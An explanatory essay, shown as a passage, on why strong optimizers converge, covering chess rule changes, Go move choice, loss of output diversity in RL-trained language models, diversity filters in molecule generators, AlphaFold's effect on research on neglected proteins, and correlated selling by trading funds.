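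### Changing the rules

Another response is to change the game so that old preparation no longer helps. Tomašev and colleagues tested nine small rule changes with AlphaZero. For each change, they trained a network from scratch and had it play itself in 10,000 fast games and 1,000 slower ones.

They measured choice by applying the Shannon diversity from the first section, exp(*H*), to the probabilities the network gives each move before it calculates. They then computed the entropy of the first 20 half-moves together, which gives the effective number of plausible openings. For classical chess, this entropy is less than half that of a player who picks legal moves at random. Halving the entropy means taking the square root of the effective number, so if there were a trillion equally likely legal openings, fewer than a million would be plausible.

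Removing castling, which tucks the king behind its pawns for safety, gave both sides an average of at least one more plausible option at each of the first 20 half-moves. It also made the Berlin Defense much less attractive, because White usually answers it by castling. Games without castling also ended in draws less often.

However, more choice doesn't always mean fewer draws. When pawns could move only one square at a time, players had substantially more plausible moves than in classical chess, but this was one of the variants with the most draws. Counting stalemate as a win reduced draws by 2.4% in fast games but only 0.8% in slower ones.

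These figures reflect one trained network's estimates of plausible play. For classical chess, Tomašev and colleagues found that AlphaZero strongly favored the Berlin, but two of the four networks studied by McGrath and colleagues strongly favored the other reply. A single network can therefore make the game look narrower than it is. The figures also can't show how people would play a variant after studying it with engines for years. The first no-castling tournament took place in Chennai in January 2020, and players could prepare for later ones much as they do for classical chess.

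Chess960, also called freestyle chess or Fischer random chess, makes that harder. Former world champion Bobby Fischer devised it to reduce the role of memorized openings. The pieces on the back row start in one of 960 arrangements, chosen at random and the same for both sides. Engines can analyze all 960 starting positions, but nobody can memorize a full set of openings for each. Carlsen, who gave up his world title after a draining defense in 2021, has become one of its main promoters.

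Starting the pieces in different places makes the opening moves more varied almost automatically. Players' plans may not diversify as much, because players can apply the same general ideas, such as controlling the center and protecting the king, to every starting position.

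## Why do strong optimizers converge, and when do they not?

Suppose three moves in a Go position win 52%, 51.5% and 50% of games. Players can't see these figures, so they estimate them and sometimes choose a worse move. A common model of such mistakes makes the chance of choosing move *i* proportional to

$$
\exp(v_i / T)
$$

where $v_i$ is the move's winning percentage and *T* is the amount of noise in players' judgment. At *T* = 3 points, players split about 42%, 36% and 22% between the three moves. At *T* = 0.1, more than 99% choose the best one. The effective number of moves (Shannon diversity) falls from 2.9 to 1.04.

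The variety in this example disappears only because players evaluate the moves more accurately. They don't copy each other, and the moves are as good as they were before. Players' average chance of winning rises from 51.4% to 52%, so some of the variety consisted of small mistakes. The same was probably true of Go corners before programs could measure such mistakes.

A program that displays winning chances lowers *T* for all its users at once, and copying adds to the effect. Beheim cites evidence that Go players choose moves partly because they are popular, even after allowing for how well the moves perform. Errors in the program can also cause convergence. If it overrated the 50% move by three points, its users would converge on that move.

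### When several strategies survive

Convergence follows when one option is best and stays best however many people choose it. If two moves instead tie for best, each winning 52% of games, players split evenly between them at any level of noise. In theory, chess has many such ties, because with perfect play every position is a win, a draw or a loss, and all the moves that keep a draw are equally good. But nobody plays perfectly, so players and engines rank these moves by their practical chances. At *T* = 0.1, a gap of 0.07 points is enough to make one move twice as popular as another.

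Hidden information is a more reliable source of variety. Game theorists call a strategy pure if it always makes the same choice in the same situation, and mixed if it chooses at random with fixed probabilities. Chess and Go always have an optimal pure strategy because both players see everything. Poker players need mixed strategies because opponents could otherwise infer their cards from how they bet.

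Suppose the pot holds $100 and a player has either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one, with equal probability. She can bet $100 or nothing, and her opponent can call or fold. If she never bluffs, her opponent will fold whenever she bets, and her good hands will earn nothing extra. If she always bluffs, her opponent will always call. Her best strategy is to bet every good hand and half of the worthless ones. One bet in three is then a bluff, and her opponent, who risks $100 to win $200, does equally well by calling or folding. By similar arithmetic, the opponent should call half the time.

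Optimal poker play therefore stays varied from hand to hand, but players can still become more alike, since they may all learn to bluff at the same rate. In the first section's terms, each player's own diversity (alpha) then stays high while the diversity between players (beta) falls to 1. Chess players also have some hidden information, their opening preparation, which is one reason they try to be unpredictable.

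Crowding can also preserve variety by lowering the payoff of popular strategies. Suppose opponents prepare more for common moves, so that a move's chance of winning falls in proportion to its popularity, by 3 percentage points if everybody plays it and 1.5 if half do. With the three moves from the earlier example, players with perfect judgment would split about 58% to 42% between the two better ones. Each of those moves would then win 50.25% of games, and nobody would play the third. Crowded trades in financial markets lose value in a similar way.

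Professional basketball shows that convergence doesn't require superhuman AI. A shot from behind the three-point line earns three points, and other shots in open play earn two. If players make 36% of threes and 40% of long two-point shots, a three is worth 1.08 points on average and a long two 0.80. The arithmetic is simple, but teams changed their play on a large scale only as they relied more on statistical analysis. The average team in the National Basketball Association attempted about 18 threes a game in the 2011–12 season and about 37 in 2024–25.

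Crowding limits this shift. When defenders guard the three-point line more closely, threes become harder and shots from elsewhere become easier. A team should stop moving toward threes once another three-point attempt is worth no more than another two-point attempt. Each team therefore keeps taking both kinds of shot, although all teams may settle on much the same mixture.

### Why counter-strategies matter less near the top

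Strategies can also survive by countering one another. In rock-paper-scissors, each option beats another and loses to the third, so none is best. Game theorists call such a loop a cycle. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argue in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that the games people enjoy have many cycles among middling strategies and few among very strong or very weak ones. If height represents skill and width the amount of cycling, such a game is shaped like a spinning top.

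The middle can be extremely wide. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. In their construction, each player first identifies their strategy with a code of stones on one half of the board. Either player can still win after that, so each looks up whether their strategy is supposed to beat the other and plays to win or lose. Nobody would play Go like this, so the proof shows only how much cycling the rules allow.

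The top is narrow in games without hidden information because a perfect strategy can't belong to a cycle, and strategies close to perfect have few mistakes left for a specialized opponent to exploit. If two perfect players meet twice and swap colors, neither can come out behind. A perfect strategy therefore never loses such a pair of games to anyone, whereas every strategy in a cycle loses to another member.

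To test the idea, the researchers built about 1,000 artificial players for each of several games. They varied how far ahead the players searched, gave them different random seeds, and made some of them try to lose. They then calculated which mix of players nobody could beat on average, set those players aside, and repeated the calculation with the rest. The size of each group indicates how many strategies matter at that level of skill. The groups were largest at intermediate skill levels and smaller among the strongest and weakest players. In Go on a 3 × 3 board, even the strongest group contained more than one strategy.

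Colonel Blotto was an exception. In this game, two players secretly divide their soldiers among several battlefields, and whoever sends more soldiers to a battlefield wins it. An opponent who knows the division can beat it, so players have to keep varying how they divide their soldiers. The groups grew larger as skill increased, because better play required mixing more strategies.

Human chess also fits the spinning top. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (Sanjaya, Wang and Yang, 2021) analyzed more than a billion online games and found the most cycling at ratings of about 1,300 to 1,700. *JiangJun* (2023) reports the same shape for people playing xiangqi, or Chinese chess. There is less evidence about the very best play. Many of the artificial players played small games such as tic-tac-toe and Connect Four. Deep searches may also find the same moves whatever the random seed, so the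 strongest artificial players may have been alike partly because of how the researchers made them.

Learners may need a lot of variety to become strong, even if strong players need little. Czarnecki and colleagues simulated learning by repeatedly replacing the oldest strategy in a population with one that beat the whole population on average. Small populations repeatedly learned to beat one style and then lost to another. In most of the games, populations above a critical size reached the best strategy.

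### How training narrows a language model

Language models can lose variety during training. After learning to predict text, a model often goes through reinforcement learning, in which it produces many outputs, a scoring rule rewards some of them, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. In mathematics and coding, software can check the answers automatically, and researchers call training that uses these checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

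Suppose a model attempts a problem 100 times, solves it 30 times with algebra and 10 times with geometry, and is rewarded for each correct solution. Training strengthens algebra more because it was rewarded more often, although both methods are correct. Algebra then receives an even larger share of the rewards in the next round. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this loss of variety to the goal of maximizing average reward and argues that too little exploration can't fully explain it.

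Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which they call the reference. Training then maximizes the average reward minus β times $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \Vert \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, where π is the trained model's distribution over outputs, π_ref is the reference's, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the quantity used in the turnover measure, with natural logarithms. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the solution in a few lines. If *R(y)* is the reward for output *y* and λ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one, the best distribution satisfies

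$$
R(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0
$$

and rearranging gives

$$
\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(y)}{\beta}\right)
$$

This is the formula from the noise example with reward in place of winning percentage and β in place of *T*, except that the reference model also gives each output a starting weight. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that physicists call this form a Boltzmann distribution.

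*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) points out that two outputs with equal rewards keep their original ratio. If algebra was three times as common as geometry, it stays three times as common for any β. When rewards differ, a weak penalty magnifies the difference. At β = 0.001, a reward advantage of 0.01 multiplies an output's frequency relative to its rival by about 22,000. A stronger penalty keeps more variety, but also more of the starting model's mistakes.

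The formula describes the ideal end point, but real training samples only a few outputs at a time, so a rare method can disappear before training has rewarded it often. In one experiment in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), adding a weak penalty hardly changed how often a model solved problems on the first attempt. But the model solved far fewer problems within 128 attempts than one trained without the penalty.

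### Does this training narrow what models can solve?

Yue and colleagues used a measure called pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If a model has a 20% chance of solving each of ten problems, its pass@1 is 20%, but it will almost certainly solve all ten within 256 attempts at each. If training raises that chance to 50% for eight problems and lowers it to zero for the other two, pass@1 doubles to 40% while pass@256 falls to 80%.

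They found this kind of trade-off in mathematics, coding and problems with images. Trained models did better with one attempt, but their starting models overtook them with tens or hundreds. In one run, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell. To check for lucky guesses, they read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in one benchmark. For 24 of the 25 problems that the starting model solved, at least one attempt contained correct reasoning.

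This suggests that training mainly made models better at choosing among solutions they could already produce. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning* (2026) supports this. A small model got 29 problems wrong before training and right afterwards, but the untrained model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. By contrast, Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on a stronger model's worked solutions could solve problems it could not have solved before. Professionals who study Go programs are in a somewhat similar position, since they can learn moves they had not found themselves.

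*Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (Zhou and Li, 2026) located the loss more precisely with a number puzzle called Countdown. The player combines three or four given numbers to reach a target, for example using 4, 5, 7 and 9 to make 24, and software can list every solution. Between steps 50 and 275 of training, a model's single-attempt success rate (pass@1) rose from 5.1% to 28.5%, while the share of all possible solutions that it found in 320 attempts fell from 34% to 11%.

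The model mostly stopped beginning certain solutions, though it could still finish many of them. When Zhou and Li supplied the first number and operation, its success rate on neglected types of solution rose from 1.8% to 21.2%. Before any training, the model found only about 10% of the solutions, and fewer than 3% of its answers were in a valid format. Training therefore widened the range of solutions the model could find in practice before narrowing it.

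In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that a falling pass@256 can hide progress. Training typically samples about eight attempts per problem. If one succeeds, the estimated chance of success is one in eight, and the chance of failing 256 times in a row is practically zero. Further training on that problem can barely improve its pass@256, but it can still make the model's methods less varied.

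In their experiment, average pass@1 on two difficult benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between the fifth and twentieth pass through the data, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The trained model solved some problems that the starting model had never solved in 256 attempts, but it failed on a larger number that the starting model could solve. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems that went unsolved in eight attempts, pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the starting model's level.

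In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained models for longer than usual and reported improvements for many values of *k*, including on tasks that the starting models never solved in any number of attempts. NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that the gains shrank after thousands of training steps and that performance sometimes began to decline.

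The strategies a model starts with may explain part of the disagreement. *Select and Improve* (2026) compared models that had learned to reason forward, backward or both ways. Reinforcement learning taught the model with both methods to choose the one that suited each problem. The models with one method improved at first, then stalled at about 60% and 50% accuracy on harder problems because they had no other method to choose.

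There is good evidence that this kind of training can make a model's methods less varied. Whether the training also limits what the model can solve seems to depend on the starting model, the training problems and how long the training lasts. Most of these experiments used fairly small open models, so they are weaker evidence about the largest models.

### Keeping variety on purpose

One remedy, from GX-Chen and colleagues, is to raise the reward for good but rare outputs until the formula gives them the same probability as common good ones. This increased variety without lowering quality, both in language models and in a model that designs molecules, which may otherwise keep repeating one compound.

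Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, instead prompt a model to try several solution methods during training and keep any one of them from dominating. They prove that a fixed penalty for diverging from the starting model can't always prevent collapse, because a large enough difference in reward outweighs it. In their experiments, models trained in the usual ways eventually lost accuracy abruptly. Their balanced training avoided this and beat the alternatives by up to 13.4 percentage points.

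Other methods search for variety directly. Novelty search rewards behavior that differs from what the algorithm has tried before, whether or not it scores well. This can help the search escape dead ends, but it also produces many useless results. Quality-diversity algorithms look for solutions that are both good and different from one another.

MAP-Elites, a quality-diversity algorithm, keeps its solutions in a grid. For Go, one axis might measure how often a strategy attacks and the other how much territory it gives up. The algorithm makes a random change to a stored strategy, tests the result and finds the matching cell. It stores the new strategy there if the cell is empty or holds a weaker one. A cautious strategy therefore never competes with an aggressive one.

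Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying AI*, applied similar ideas to chess by training a team of ten AlphaZero players. One earned rewards only for winning. The other nine also earned a reward for placing their pieces differently, on average, from their most similar teammate. This extra reward fell to zero once the two players were different enough, so that they could concentrate on winning. The team's players learned to castle at different times and favor different openings and pawn structures.

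The team solved about twice as many puzzles as an ordinary AlphaZero on a set designed to defeat chess engines. That set has only 15 puzzles, and the team can get credit for a puzzle if any of its players solves it. By the same count, the team solved 3% more puzzles than its win-only player on two larger, easier sets. The gain was only 0.5% when a rule had to choose one player's answer without knowing the solution.

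In matches against an ordinary AlphaZero, the win-only player was about 30 Elo points stronger. It was the best player overall but not the best in any single opening. Choosing a player for each opening based on its results in other games from that opening raised the advantage to 50 points, a score of about 57%. The players had roughly a tenth of a second per move, and many games started from lopsided positions that the researchers had chosen to avoid draws.

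On another set of puzzles, the diverse players solved more than the win-only player did with the same number of attempts from different random seeds, so extra attempts alone don't explain the benefit.

The team also reports a small test of the spinning-top idea. Across 3,233 opening positions, the players chose an average of 2.45 different moves per position when they examined 400 continuations, and 1.65 when they examined 100,000. Stronger play was less varied, as the theory predicts. But the players had also trained with 400 continuations per move, so they may instead have learned to differ most at that level of search.

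## Does AI widen or narrow the search for new drugs?

Most drugs are small molecules that work by binding to a protein, called the target. Searching for a new drug involves choosing a disease, a target and a molecule, and AI may affect each choice differently. For example, a program that designs a thousand unusual molecules for one popular target widens the range of molecules but not of targets.

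### Chemists had favorites before AI

Whether AI narrows the search depends on how widely chemists searched without it. Jia, Lynch and colleagues (2019), in *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis*, studied which ingredients, called amines, chemists use to grow a family of metal oxide crystals. These crystals aren't drugs, but the team could use them to test whether the popular ingredients are chosen because they work better.

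Published crystal structures contained 415 different amines, but the 70 most common appeared in 79% of the structures. The effective number of amines (Shannon diversity, as in the first section) is at most about 165. The team then ran 548 experiments under randomly chosen conditions, using 55 amines that were all easy to buy. Seventeen of the 27 popular amines and 21 of the 28 others produced at least one good crystal.

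Chemists' habits can also carry over into AI. Jia and colleagues trained one model on reactions that people had chosen and another on random reactions. The model trained on people's choices predicted 69% of new outcomes correctly, while the one trained on random reactions predicted 79% correctly with a fifth less data. The test reactions were also random, which probably favored the second model. But in all 23 cases where the models disagreed, the model trained on people's choices predicted failure, and 16 of those reactions worked.

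Sticking to a favorite is sometimes the right choice. Jia and colleagues mention an additive for crystallizing proteins that works 59% of the time but appears in only 36% of database entries. Researchers would have done better to use it more and experiment less.

Drug researchers also cluster on familiar targets. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) cites an estimate that drugs could act on as many as 4,500 human proteins, but approved drugs target only about 15% of them. Much of the research still focuses on proteins that scientists knew before they mapped the human genome in the early 2000s. Economists call this the streetlight effect, after the man who looks for his lost keys under a street lamp because the light is better there. Each experiment on a familiar protein makes the next one easier, which attracts more experiments.

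### How a program designs a molecule

Many generators write molecules as text. In a notation called SMILES, ethanol, the alcohol in drinks, is CCO, for two carbon atoms and an oxygen atom, with the hydrogen left out. REINVENT, a widely used open-source generator, works in four steps:

1. A neural network learns to write valid molecules, one symbol at a time, from a large collection of known ones. The trained network is called the prior.
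2. A copy of the prior, called the agent, writes a batch of perhaps 100 molecules.
3. A scoring function rates each molecule from 0 to 1.
4. Training makes high-scoring molecules more likely, and the agent writes the next batch.

The score can combine several goals, such as binding to the target and dissolving in water. *Uncertainty-aware reinforcement learning for chemical language models* (2026) describes how the current version, REINVENT4, puts the goals on a common scale and weights each one. Software usually predicts these properties, because no laboratory could make and test every molecule in every batch.

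If *S(c)* is the score of molecule *c*, training moves the agent's log-probability for that molecule toward

$$
\log P_{\mathrm{aug}}(c) = \log P_{\mathrm{prior}}(c) + \sigma\, S(c)
$$

where σ sets the strength of the reward. This is the previous section's formula for training with a reference model, with the prior as the reference and σ in place of 1/β. In a standard REINVENT4 setup, *Generating π-Functional Molecules Using STGG+ with Active Learning* (2025) used σ = 128. In theory, a molecule that scored 0.1 higher than an equally familiar rival would then become about 360,000 times as likely.

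Once the agent finds a good molecule, small changes to it usually score well too, so the agent can keep earning rewards without exploring different structures. *Memory-assisted reinforcement learning for diverse molecular de novo design* (Blaschke, Engkvist and colleagues, 2020) describes generators that repeatedly produce the same core, changing only the position of a single attached group.

### When are two molecules alike?

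To compare molecules, software lists the structural features of each one, such as an atom together with its neighbors. Chemists call this list a fingerprint. The Tanimoto similarity of two molecules is the number of features they share divided by the number that appear in either:

$$
T = \frac{c}{a + b - c}
$$

where *a* and *b* are the numbers of features in each molecule and *c* is the number they share. If one molecule has 40 features, the other has 50 and they share 30, there are 60 different features in total, and the similarity is 30/60 = 0.5. A value of 0 means no shared features, and 1 means identical fingerprints.

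Researchers have no agreed cutoff for calling two molecules similar. Blaschke and colleagues used a cutoff of 0.4 to decide whether a generated molecule resembled a known active one, and 0.6 to decide whether the generator was repeating itself. If both tests used the same fingerprint, the pair in the example would count as similar in the first and different in the second.

Another approach is to compare scaffolds. A molecule's scaffold is its rings and the chains that link them, without the side groups. The number of different scaffolds in a set is its richness, but replacing one carbon atom in a ring with nitrogen is enough to create a new scaffold. A stricter count treats all atoms as carbon and all bonds as single, so it compares only the layout of rings and chains, which chemists call the carbon skeleton.

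Neither kind of measure shows how much of chemical space, the range of possible molecules, a generator has reached. Researchers can estimate this coverage by counting how many known active molecules are similar to at least one generated molecule. If 100 molecules are known to bind to a target and the generator produces molecules similar to 30 of them, its coverage is 30%. A thousand variants of one known drug might cover only 1%. But a generator that copied all 100 would have 100% coverage without producing anything new, so *Novelty and Coverage* (2024) proposes a score that combines coverage with novelty.

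### Stopping the generator from repeating itself

Blaschke and colleagues gave REINVENT a memory, now usually called a diversity filter. It sorts high-scoring molecules into groups of similar ones. Once a group contains 25 molecules, any more that belong in it earn no reward, so the agent has to look for different kinds of molecules.

They tested several versions of the filter on the dopamine D2 receptor, a well-studied drug target. In each run, the agent generated 30,000 molecules, and a separate model predicted which would be active.

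| | Different molecules predicted active | Scaffolds | Carbon skeletons |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 5,143 | 2,635 | 1,949 |
| Filter on identical scaffolds | 22,312 | 14,850 | 8,220 |
| Filter on similar skeletons | 22,784 | 20,712 | 16,434 |

Without a filter, the agent wasted most of the run on repeats and molecules that the model rated as inactive. With either filter, it found more than four times as many promising molecules, so more variety did not mean lower scores. For a serotonin receptor, the filters only roughly doubled the number of promising molecules. The dopamine agent learned at five times the rate of the serotonin agent, which may be why it got stuck more easily.

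The results of the two filters also depend on how each defines similarity. An agent can get around a ban on identical scaffolds by changing one atom in a ring. *Utilizing Reinforcement Learning for de novo Drug Design* (2023) likewise notes that such a filter increases the number of scaffolds almost by design but does not necessarily produce new layouts. The filter on similar skeletons is harder to evade and led to twice as many skeletons.

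However, the most varied set of molecules did not contain the most that resembled known active ones. Blaschke and colleagues had kept some known active molecules out of the activity model's training data. The agent generated 759 molecules resembling them without a filter, 6,130 with the filter on identical scaffolds, and 3,794 with the filter on similar skeletons, which produced the most varied set. That set may have contained new kinds of active molecules, or the model may have incorrectly predicted that its molecules were active. Laboratory tests would be needed to find out.

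*Diversity-Aware Reinforcement Learning for de novo Drug Design* (2024) found that combining the penalty for repeats with a bonus for exploration produced more variety than the penalty alone. REINVENT4 now filters identical scaffolds by default, so developers have largely dealt with the crudest form of repetition. The prior also limits variety, though less obviously, because it was trained on molecules that chemists had chosen to make and publish, and its output tends to resemble them.

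### How new are the molecules?

In 2019 Insilico Medicine reported that its generative program had taken 21 days to find molecules that block DDR1, a protein involved in fibrosis (tissue scarring). The program produced 30,000 structures. The researchers filtered these, selected 40, and made the six that looked easiest to synthesize. Four of the six blocked the protein in laboratory tests, and the team tested one in mice.

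Walters and Murcko (2020) published a critical response, *Assessing the impact of generative AI on medicinal chemistry*. Both had ties to Relay Therapeutics, another drug discovery company. Insilico's account of the dispute, *After the Paper*, reports the objection that the molecule tested in mice resembled ponatinib, an existing cancer drug. The company answers that a team with a small budget makes the molecules cheapest to synthesize, and that this one was still new enough to patent.

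Both sides can be right, because a molecule can be legally new and still differ only slightly from an existing drug. Insilico's answer also suggests that some narrowing happens after the program has finished. If familiar molecules are easier to make, a team that picks six out of 30,000 partly by ease of synthesis will tend to pick familiar ones, even if the original set was varied.

*AI-Designed Molecules in Drug Discovery, Structural Novelty Evaluation, and Implications* (2025) reviewed 71 published cases and found that how derivative the molecules were depended on the design method. Ligand-based models learn from molecules already known to act on the target. In 58.1% of the cases that used them, the new molecules had a maximum Tanimoto similarity to known ones above 0.4. Structure-based models instead use the shape of the target protein (Vost, Ziv and Deane, 2025), and only 17.9% of the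 cases that used them exceeded 0.4. The percentages match 25 of 43 cases and 5 of 28, so the groups are small but the difference is large.

Part of the difference may come from the targets. Researchers often use structure-based methods when they know few molecules that bind to a protein, and the fewer known molecules there are, the less likely a new one is to resemble any of them. The review also warns that fingerprints can miss a shared scaffold, so some molecules with low similarity may be less original than they look.

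These percentages would mean more alongside the same figures for drugs that chemists designed without AI. Freilich and Rai made a similar comparison in *Using Patents to Assess the Novelty of AI-Generated Drugs*, using structures taken from patents. In their preliminary results, the average AI-generated drug was no more novel than the controls. This is evidence against the claim that AI finds especially original drugs, but it doesn't show that AI narrows the search.

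Antibiotics provide better examples of novelty. In 2020 a team at MIT used a neural network to search a library of existing compounds and found halicin, which researchers had previously studied as a diabetes drug. It killed several kinds of resistant bacteria, and its chemical structure was unlike those of standard antibiotics. In 2025 MIT researchers used generative models to design new molecules, including one that worked against drug-resistant gonorrhea and one against MRSA, a resistant staph infection, in mice.

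pharmaphorum's *Patentability and predictability in AI-assisted drug discovery* describes another antibiotic search in more detail. Models first predicted which compounds would kill bacteria, then which would harm human cells. This left a few thousand candidates. The researchers kept only those with novel structures and tested a handful. The ones that worked belonged to a single structural class, so they were new compared with older antibiotics but similar to one another. The novelty also came partly from the researchers, who had filtered for it.

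### Did AlphaFold lead researchers to neglected proteins?

Structure-based design requires the shape of the target protein, and determining that shape by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. AlphaFold2, a program from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. In July 2021 DeepMind released hundreds of thousands of predicted structures in a public database, which held more than 200 million a year later.

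Hill and Stein used this release as a natural experiment. Only about 8% of the roughly 570,000 proteins in a curated database already had an experimental structure. A prediction added little for those proteins, but for the others it was often the first detailed picture of their structure. They counted papers about each protein from 2017 to 2024, excluding papers that reported structures.

Before AlphaFold, research on proteins with solved structures and research on those without had followed similar trends. Afterwards, research on the previously unsolved proteins rose by 16 to 25% relative to the others, and the difference reached 35 to 40% by 2024. By then, papers about the previously unsolved proteins were also about 50% more likely to cite AlphaFold, which makes it less likely that the increase was a coincidence.

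This is a shift toward neglected proteins, but they started far behind. Proteins with experimental structures had averaged 9 to 18 times as many papers as the rest. If the ratio was ten to one, a relative gain of 40% for the neglected proteins would reduce it to about seven to one.

Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, found a similar change in research that draws on protein structures. The share of these papers about understudied human genes had been falling for years but leveled off after 2021. They estimate a 29% increase relative to the 2020 level, though much of that increase seems to reflect an avoided decline.

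There is more disagreement about which structures researchers determine by experiment. Sun and colleagues examined 245,396 structures in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of these structures. The share devoted to novel proteins fell by 1.2 percentage points a year before AlphaFold, then stopped falling. By late 2024 it was 4.4 points higher than it would have been if the earlier trend had continued. The change was concentrated in proteins for which AlphaFold made confident predictions.

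*How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It compared proteins by how much of their structure AlphaFold could predict with confidence. For proteins that AlphaFold could confidently predict in full, the number of new structures rose by 41%, and the number of follow-up structures of proteins already in the archive rose by 64%. First structures of unsolved proteins did not increase, and the proteins that researchers solved for the first time were more often close relatives of solved ones. Structures of known proteins in new shapes or bound to other molecules became more common, while new folds became rarer.

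The definitions explain some of this conflict. Sun and colleagues group proteins that share at least 70% of their sequence and call a protein novel if nobody had solved one from its group. Mohnen and Gans measure how far a protein is from its nearest solved relative. A protein that shares 60% of its sequence with a solved one could therefore be novel in the first study and close to existing knowledge in the second. Sun and colleagues also measure shares of structures against a falling trend, whereas Mohnen and Gans estimate changes in the number of structures. But these differences may not fully explain why Sun and colleagues found the shift toward novelty where predictions were good, while Mohnen and Gans found no increase in first structures there.

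If AlphaFold did widen research, Sun and colleagues have an explanation. They argue that a tool shifts researchers toward the projects whose chance of success it raises by the largest proportion. Suppose a project on a familiar protein has a 50% chance of success and one on an obscure protein has a 5% chance. If the two cost the same, a researcher should choose the obscure protein only if success there is worth more than ten times as much. If a tool raises the chances to 60% and 15%, that threshold falls to four times, so more researchers will choose the obscure protein. A tool that helped only with the familiar protein would have the opposite effect.

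Ligand-based drug design is probably a tool of the second kind, because it needs known molecules to learn from. Hill and Stein report that only 1% of the proteins they studied had any drug-activity data recorded between 2017 and 2024, so few of them give a ligand-based model much data to learn from. These proteins come from many species, though, and most would never be drug targets. Structure-based design can start from an AlphaFold prediction, so it could help with neglected targets too.

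So far, drug researchers don't seem to have followed the biologists. Hill and Stein found no significant increase in early drug testing on proteins whose structures were previously unsolved, relative to other proteins. Their estimate is imprecise, and their data leave out most unpublished tests by companies. They suggest that a structure alone isn't enough, since nobody will invest in a drug before learning what the protein does and whether it matters in a disease. The increase in basic research may eventually supply that knowledge.

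Innovation Growth Lab (2025) found stronger links between AlphaFold and applied work. Research that built on AlphaFold was 22.6 to 34.2% more likely to be cited in a patent, about the same increase as for other frontier advances. But we can't tell from a patent citation whether the protein was neglected. The lab's *AI and science are colliding* describes the effect on applied innovation as moderate and mixed, and the effect on exploration as positive.

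The companies that use AI most have not all chosen new targets either. BiopharmaTrend's *A Landscape of AI-discovered Molecules and Target Novelty Analysis* covers the leading programs of nine such companies. Some of the targets were highly novel, and a few came from AI, but others were old and well known.

### New drugs for which diseases?

Insilico used software to find a target for rentosertib, its drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. *After the Paper* says that the company's programs analyzed biological data, patents and publications and proposed 20 new targets, and that the company then narrowed the list. *Current status of computational approaches for small molecule drug discovery* says the company chose the protein TNIK and describes it as a novel target for the disease. Another program generated molecules to block TNIK.

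In September 2026 Insilico announced that the first patient had received rentosertib, a drug for pulmonary fibrosis, in a Phase 3 trial, usually the last stage before a company applies for approval. The company says no drug from generative AI had reached this stage before. Rentosertib is a good example of AI adding both a molecule and a target, but it didn't add a disease, because pulmonary fibrosis already had approved treatments.

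People usually choose the disease before any program starts. Users of Insilico's design software, for example, start by setting an objective. The MIT teams likewise decided to look for antibiotics, a field that many large drug companies have left because it earns them little. AI might still indirectly change which diseases people choose, if cheaper design made it worthwhile to develop drugs for rare or unprofitable ones. There is little evidence on this yet, and the closest is Hill and Stein's finding that papers linking proteins with previously unsolved structures to disease increased sharply in 2024, again relative to proteins with known structures.

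Even if AI made drug candidates cheaper to design, companies would still have to pay for clinical trials, which Hill and Stein expect to remain a major bottleneck. A company with ten times as many candidates may have the money to test only one or two in patients, and it could well pick those with the most familiar targets. Freilich and Rai plan to use their patent data to study how companies choose which candidates to test.

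## Do trading algorithms make markets move together?

A trading strategy usually loses value as it spreads, unlike a good corner pattern in Go, which stays good however many players learn it. Suppose a share is worth $100 and trades at $95, and each fund that buys it pushes the price up by $1. The first buyer stands to gain several dollars a share. After five funds have bought, the price is $100, and the next fund has to look for a different bargain. Crowding therefore encourages variety, as it does with chess openings.

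However, the five funds that did buy now depend on one another. If one needs cash and sells quickly, the price drops and the other four lose money, even if they were right about what the share is worth. If their losses force them to sell too, the price drops further, in what economists call a fire sale. This can happen even if no fund copies another, because funds that use the same data or models may buy the same shares, and funds that use the same rules for limiting risk may sell them at the same time.

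### Ten funds that might sell

Suppose ten funds hold the same stock. Each has a 10% chance of selling on a given day, and each sale lowers the price by 1%. The expected fall is 1% whether or not the funds share a signal. If they all follow the same signal, they all sell or none do, so there is a one in ten chance of a 10% fall. If their signals are independent, that chance is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion.

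The shared signal also makes the market look calmer most of the time. There are no sales on 90% of days, compared with 35% when the signals are independent. Someone watching the shared-signal market for a five-day week would probably see no sales.

Independent signals do little to stop funds from selling together if the funds share a risk limit. Suppose ten funds each have their own signal, but all of them sell once the price has fallen 3% in a day. On about 7% of days, three or more funds will sell because of their own signals, and this will lower the price enough to make the rest sell too.

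| | Independent signals | One shared signal | Independent signals, shared 3% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that nobody sells | 35% | 90% | 35% |
| Expected fall | 1% | 1% | 1.5% |
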